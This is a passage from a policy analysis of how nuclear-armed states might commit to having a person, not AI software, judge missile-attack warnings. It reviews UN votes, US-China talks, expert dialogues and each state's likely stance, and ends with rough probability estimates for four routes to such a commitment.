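Britain, France and the United States objected that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, according to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026). China gave a similar reason for abstaining. India's delegate told the committee that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI might improve the systems supporting that decision. The delegate added that states should not stigmatize a whole technology. Pakistan complained that the draft ignored AI risks outside command systems. It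 also thought the drafters had overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states run these systems and how much they disclose.

Russia's objections went further. Its delegate called the initiative premature, saying that states share no understanding of "artificial intelligence" or "human control" and that any commitment would be open to conflicting interpretations. According to a UN transcript, the delegate also argued that nuclear-armed states should be the main participants in such talks and should not separate AI from the wider subject of strategic stability. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) does not list Israel or North Korea among the states that explained their votes.

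None of these reported reasons is an objection to having a person judge a warning. Five of the nine governments wanted more recognition of AI's benefits, and a ban that let AI filter and fuse sensor data would largely meet that complaint. If those governments were sincere, they should find the narrow ban easier to accept than resolution 80/23. But Mennesson and Harjani suggest another motive, that the nuclear powers wanted to stop even a nonbinding text from creating expectations about their conduct. A precise ban would create stronger expectations.

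In a separate vote on a paragraph in the preamble about AI's technical flaws, only 104 states voted in favor and 47 abstained. Switzerland, which voted for the resolution as a whole, abstained on that paragraph partly because it seemed to imply that AI errors could directly cause nuclear incidents. A ban could avoid this dispute by stating what a person must do without explaining how AI fails.

American allies Australia and Japan split on the resolution, with Australia voting for it and Japan abstaining, but both wanted more balance between AI's risks and opportunities. A ban that explicitly permits filtering might therefore win votes among countries that rely on US nuclear protection, and their support would matter more in Washington than Mexico's.

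### What has happened since

The Assembly put the subject on the agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026. The outcome is unclear. Earlier that year, the NPT review conference failed to address AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). The United States, Russia and France had each brought a national report that mentioned human control, and a joint sentence could have drawn on those reports.

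Talks on military AI in general have moved a little further. In June 2026 governments and nongovernmental groups met in Geneva for three days. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls this the first such gathering under UN auspices. A companion resolution to 80/23 had authorized the meeting. The United States voted against that resolution too, after supporting a similar one in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the American delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over AI. That objection applies to almost any rule the UN might write. Britain and France neither opposed the companion resolution nor abstained on it, which suggests that their objection to 80/23 was specific to nuclear weapons.

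The 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons ended their first review conference in December 2026. They warned that AI in nuclear command and "early warning systems" could raise the risks of nuclear weapons, and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, according to the Associated Press' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

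Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the conference had influenced the nuclear powers anyway. She cited a new British inquiry into the treatment of nuclear test veterans and a wider French compensation law for test victims. Those steps address claims by injured people, many of them citizens of the two countries, and no comparable group is demanding changes in warning centers.

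### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The 2024 sentence on the decision to use nuclear weapons is still the most specific joint written commitment by the United States and China. After Donald Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Such a channel could help officials ask about a suspicious event, but it would not determine whether a person or a machine judges a warning.

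Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. The Chinese account, which Catherine Thorbecke quotes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), calls for keeping AI "always under human control."

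If Bessent's account is right, the agreement is broader than the 2024 sentence, because "military decisions" could include an officer's decision to report an attack. But the agreement would require only that humans be "involved," and neither government can hold the other to it without a text. The talks are better evidence that both leaders will discuss the subject than that they have agreed on anything new.

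### What experts from five of the powers think

Official statements on warning systems are guarded, so private discussions are a useful second source. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, reports on confidential dialogues among experts from China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States, the five countries that the NPT recognizes as nuclear-weapon states. The European Leadership Network ran the project with money from the US State Department, commissioning surveys of the Chinese, French, Russian and British literature and then holding two workshops.

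The surveys found interest in AI for early warning in all five countries, and general agreement that states should not fully automate nuclear decisions. The experts differed over what a human in the loop must do. In all five countries, there was little debate about AI in supporting systems, including how it might affect nuclear command. Threat characterization is one of these supporting functions, so many of these governments may never have had to form a position on it.

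In two tabletop exercises at the second workshop, participants acted out a crisis. Many chose traditional systems over AI, even for early warning, and they stressed the value of a separate warning system that did not rely on the same AI data. This is the closest available evidence that experts from all five countries might support the principle behind a ban. However, they were not speaking for their governments, and some may trust AI more now because it is much more capable than it was in 2023.

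### Britain and France

Britain and France would probably find a ban easiest to accept. Both rely on forces that could retaliate after an attack. Britain keeps at least one missile submarine at sea at all times, and France deters with submarines and aircraft. Neither has land-based missiles that it must fire within minutes or lose, so a two-minute human review would hardly affect its ability to retaliate.

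France would also gain from a ban, provided the other nuclear powers join. The French experts in Saltini's survey worried less about French use of AI than about those powers relying on it too heavily.

The two countries hesitate mainly because they want to stay close to Washington. They voted with the United States on resolution 80/23 and explained their votes jointly. French debate about nuclear deterrence is also traditionally conservative, and experts treat discussion of AI as a possible distraction. Both governments have nevertheless accepted the word "informing," and a ban would mostly require them to define it. Either would probably accept a ban within months if the United States did, but both are unlikely to go first.

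### The United States

The American warning system already works much as a ban would require, because NORAD's commander makes the formal assessment. The main benefit would come from changes in other countries. A mistaken Russian or Chinese launch would probably be aimed at the United States, so Washington has a direct interest in whether humans assess warnings in those countries.

In the United States, commanders who want faster processing may resist any rule that could slow it. The Trump administration also opposes international control of AI, so it is more likely to clarify its own policy than to sign a text drafted by a UN body.

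The May 2026 pledge makes such a clarification easy to write. It would take one sentence stating that "informing" the president includes assessing whether an attack is under way, where it came from and how large it is. The administration could present this as existing practice. It would be harder to promise that the person making the assessment has seen the sensor evidence, because that would commit the Pentagon to particular displays and training in equipment it has not yet bought.

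### India and Pakistan

India promises not to use nuclear weapons first, which gives it a strong reason to want careful human judgment. If a machine falsely reported an attack and India retaliated, India would break its promise and start a nuclear war. A state that intends to strike second also has less need to launch before incoming warheads arrive.

*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), by two analysts at the Indian think tank ORF, sees little sign that India will automate its nuclear command in the short to medium term, given the primacy of political control over the weapons and the early state of India's military AI. It also argues that India should avoid rigid doctrine while armed forces are adopting AI so quickly on the battlefield, particularly in Ukraine and West Asia. That advice weighs against any unilateral pledge by India.

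Judging by its objections at the UN, India would want a ban to permit useful AI and define its terms clearly, and a narrow ban can do both. India would probably refuse any ban tied to the NPT, which it has never joined and regards as discriminatory.

Pakistan endorsed the 2024 blueprint, which puts it formally closer to a ban than India. But its complaint about differences between command systems suggests that it would resist uniform rules on sensors, staffing and disclosure. Pakistan has no known missile-warning satellites, so it could not meet a requirement for two types of sensor, but it could still promise that a person will judge whatever evidence it has. Missiles would take only minutes to fly between India and Pakistan, so both would benefit from knowing that the other had not left the judgment to software. Pakistan would be unlikely to accept a ban that India refused, and India would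 first consider China's position.

### China

China also has a no-first-use policy, and a false alarm would threaten that policy in the same way. Saltini reports that many Chinese experts and some military officers believe AI will not replace humans in strategic decisions. Chinese analysts have also described the technology as too immature to support nuclear decisions.

China's growing early-warning force is the main obstacle. According to the Pentagon, China's posture is to launch a counterstrike before the first warheads explode. This rewards speed, as launch under attack does in the United States, but China has far less experience with such a posture and fewer old procedures to build on. China also seems to favor fusing sensor data, so a rule requiring people to examine the sensors separately could force it to redesign a system it is still building, while the United States could mostly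 keep its present arrangements. Chinese planners might reasonably see such a rule as making American practice the international standard.

But a new system is cheaper to adapt, and China could comply in its own way if the text required human judgment without prescribing sensors or staffing.

Secrecy would be harder to overcome. In the same UN debates, China objected to language on nuclear transparency in a Japanese resolution, and the American delegate accused China of building up its forces "rapidly and opaquely." China could accept a single sentence on who judges an attack, but it would be much less likely to describe its warning centers or say which officer makes the judgment. Its abstention on 80/23, when four of the other recognized powers voted no, suggests that it prefers not to commit itself. Whether it would accept even the single sentence probably depends on what it could get in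 return, such as a promise, which China already advocates, that neither country will use AI to attack the other's nuclear forces.

### Russia

Russia has the most safety to gain from a ban but is among the states least likely to accept one. Gaps in its satellite and radar coverage make independent judgment of the evidence especially valuable, as the alarms of 1983 and 1995 showed. Russian experts in Saltini's survey favored AI in narrow tasks that a ban would still allow, such as processing radar data, where they thought a malfunction would do comparatively little harm.

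Russia's dislike of undefined terms is an obstacle, but a text that described what an officer must do, without the phrase "human control," would reduce it. The text could also borrow wording from Russia's 2026 report, which stated that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in nuclear matters. Russia would find it awkward to reject the same words in a sentence about attack warning.

Russia would have other conditions even if the definitions were better. It wants nuclear-armed states to discuss AI as part of strategic stability, which for Moscow includes American missile defense, so a dispute over Golden Dome could delay a short text on warning for years. The ban might also cover Perimeter, the Soviet-built retaliation system, if Russia still relies on its sensors to identify an attack. Russia also regards how it maintains human control as its own affair. It might repeat its general pledge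 in a joint statement, but it would probably reject any text specifying how people must judge whether an attack is real.

### Israel and North Korea

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it can hardly promise how it would judge a warning before using them. It might follow a ban in practice without announcing it. An exemption for interceptors would matter to Israel because it depends on rapid missile defense.

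North Korea is the least likely of the nine nuclear-armed states to accept a ban. Its 2022 law on nuclear forces requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. "Automatically" may mean that officers already have their orders, with no machine involved. Either way, the law is meant to convince enemies that killing the leadership would not prevent retaliation, and a public promise to check the evidence before striking would weaken that threat.

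### The likely routes

The table ranks four ways states could commit to having a person assess the evidence before leaders receive a report of an attack. The percentages are rough judgments of the chance that each will happen by the end of 2029.

| Route | What would count | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel national statements | At least two nuclear-armed states each publish the commitment | 30% |
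| US-China text | A written agreement that covers warning as well as use | 10% |
| Five-power statement | China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States adopt the commitment together | 5% |
| Treaty | A binding agreement that includes at least one nuclear-armed state | 1% or less |

National statements come first because they require no negotiation or shared definitions. The United States, Britain and France could issue them by explaining a word they already use, and resolution 80/23 calls for published national policies of this kind. The chance that they will do so is still well below 50%, because no government has shown interest in being more specific, and the American pledge became vaguer in one respect between 2022 and 2026. The first statements would also come from the countries that need to change their practice least. Their main value might be as a model that India or China could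 copy without appearing to give in to anyone.

A US-China text would do more, because China's procedures are still taking shape. The two governments could use their existing dialogue to add "and the assessment of an attack" to the 2024 wording, leaving the details to each side. But Trump and Xi have so far produced only general language on human control, and both militaries have reasons to avoid describing their warning systems. An agreement is most likely to come as a small item at a summit where the leaders want something to announce.

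In January 2022, the leaders of the five recognized nuclear powers jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later, and agreement among the five has been much harder since. They might still jointly affirm human control over nuclear use, since each has already done so separately. Extending that affirmation to nuclear warning would require Russia to drop its demand for a wider negotiation. An agreement among the five would also leave out India and Pakistan, which have some of the shortest warning times.

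A treaty would face all of these objections at once. The United States opposes global rules on AI, Russia disputes the terms, China guards its secrets, and the US Senate would have to approve the treaty by a two-thirds vote. States without nuclear weapons could write a treaty on their own, as they did to ban nuclear weapons, but it would not bind any state that runs a nuclear warning center.
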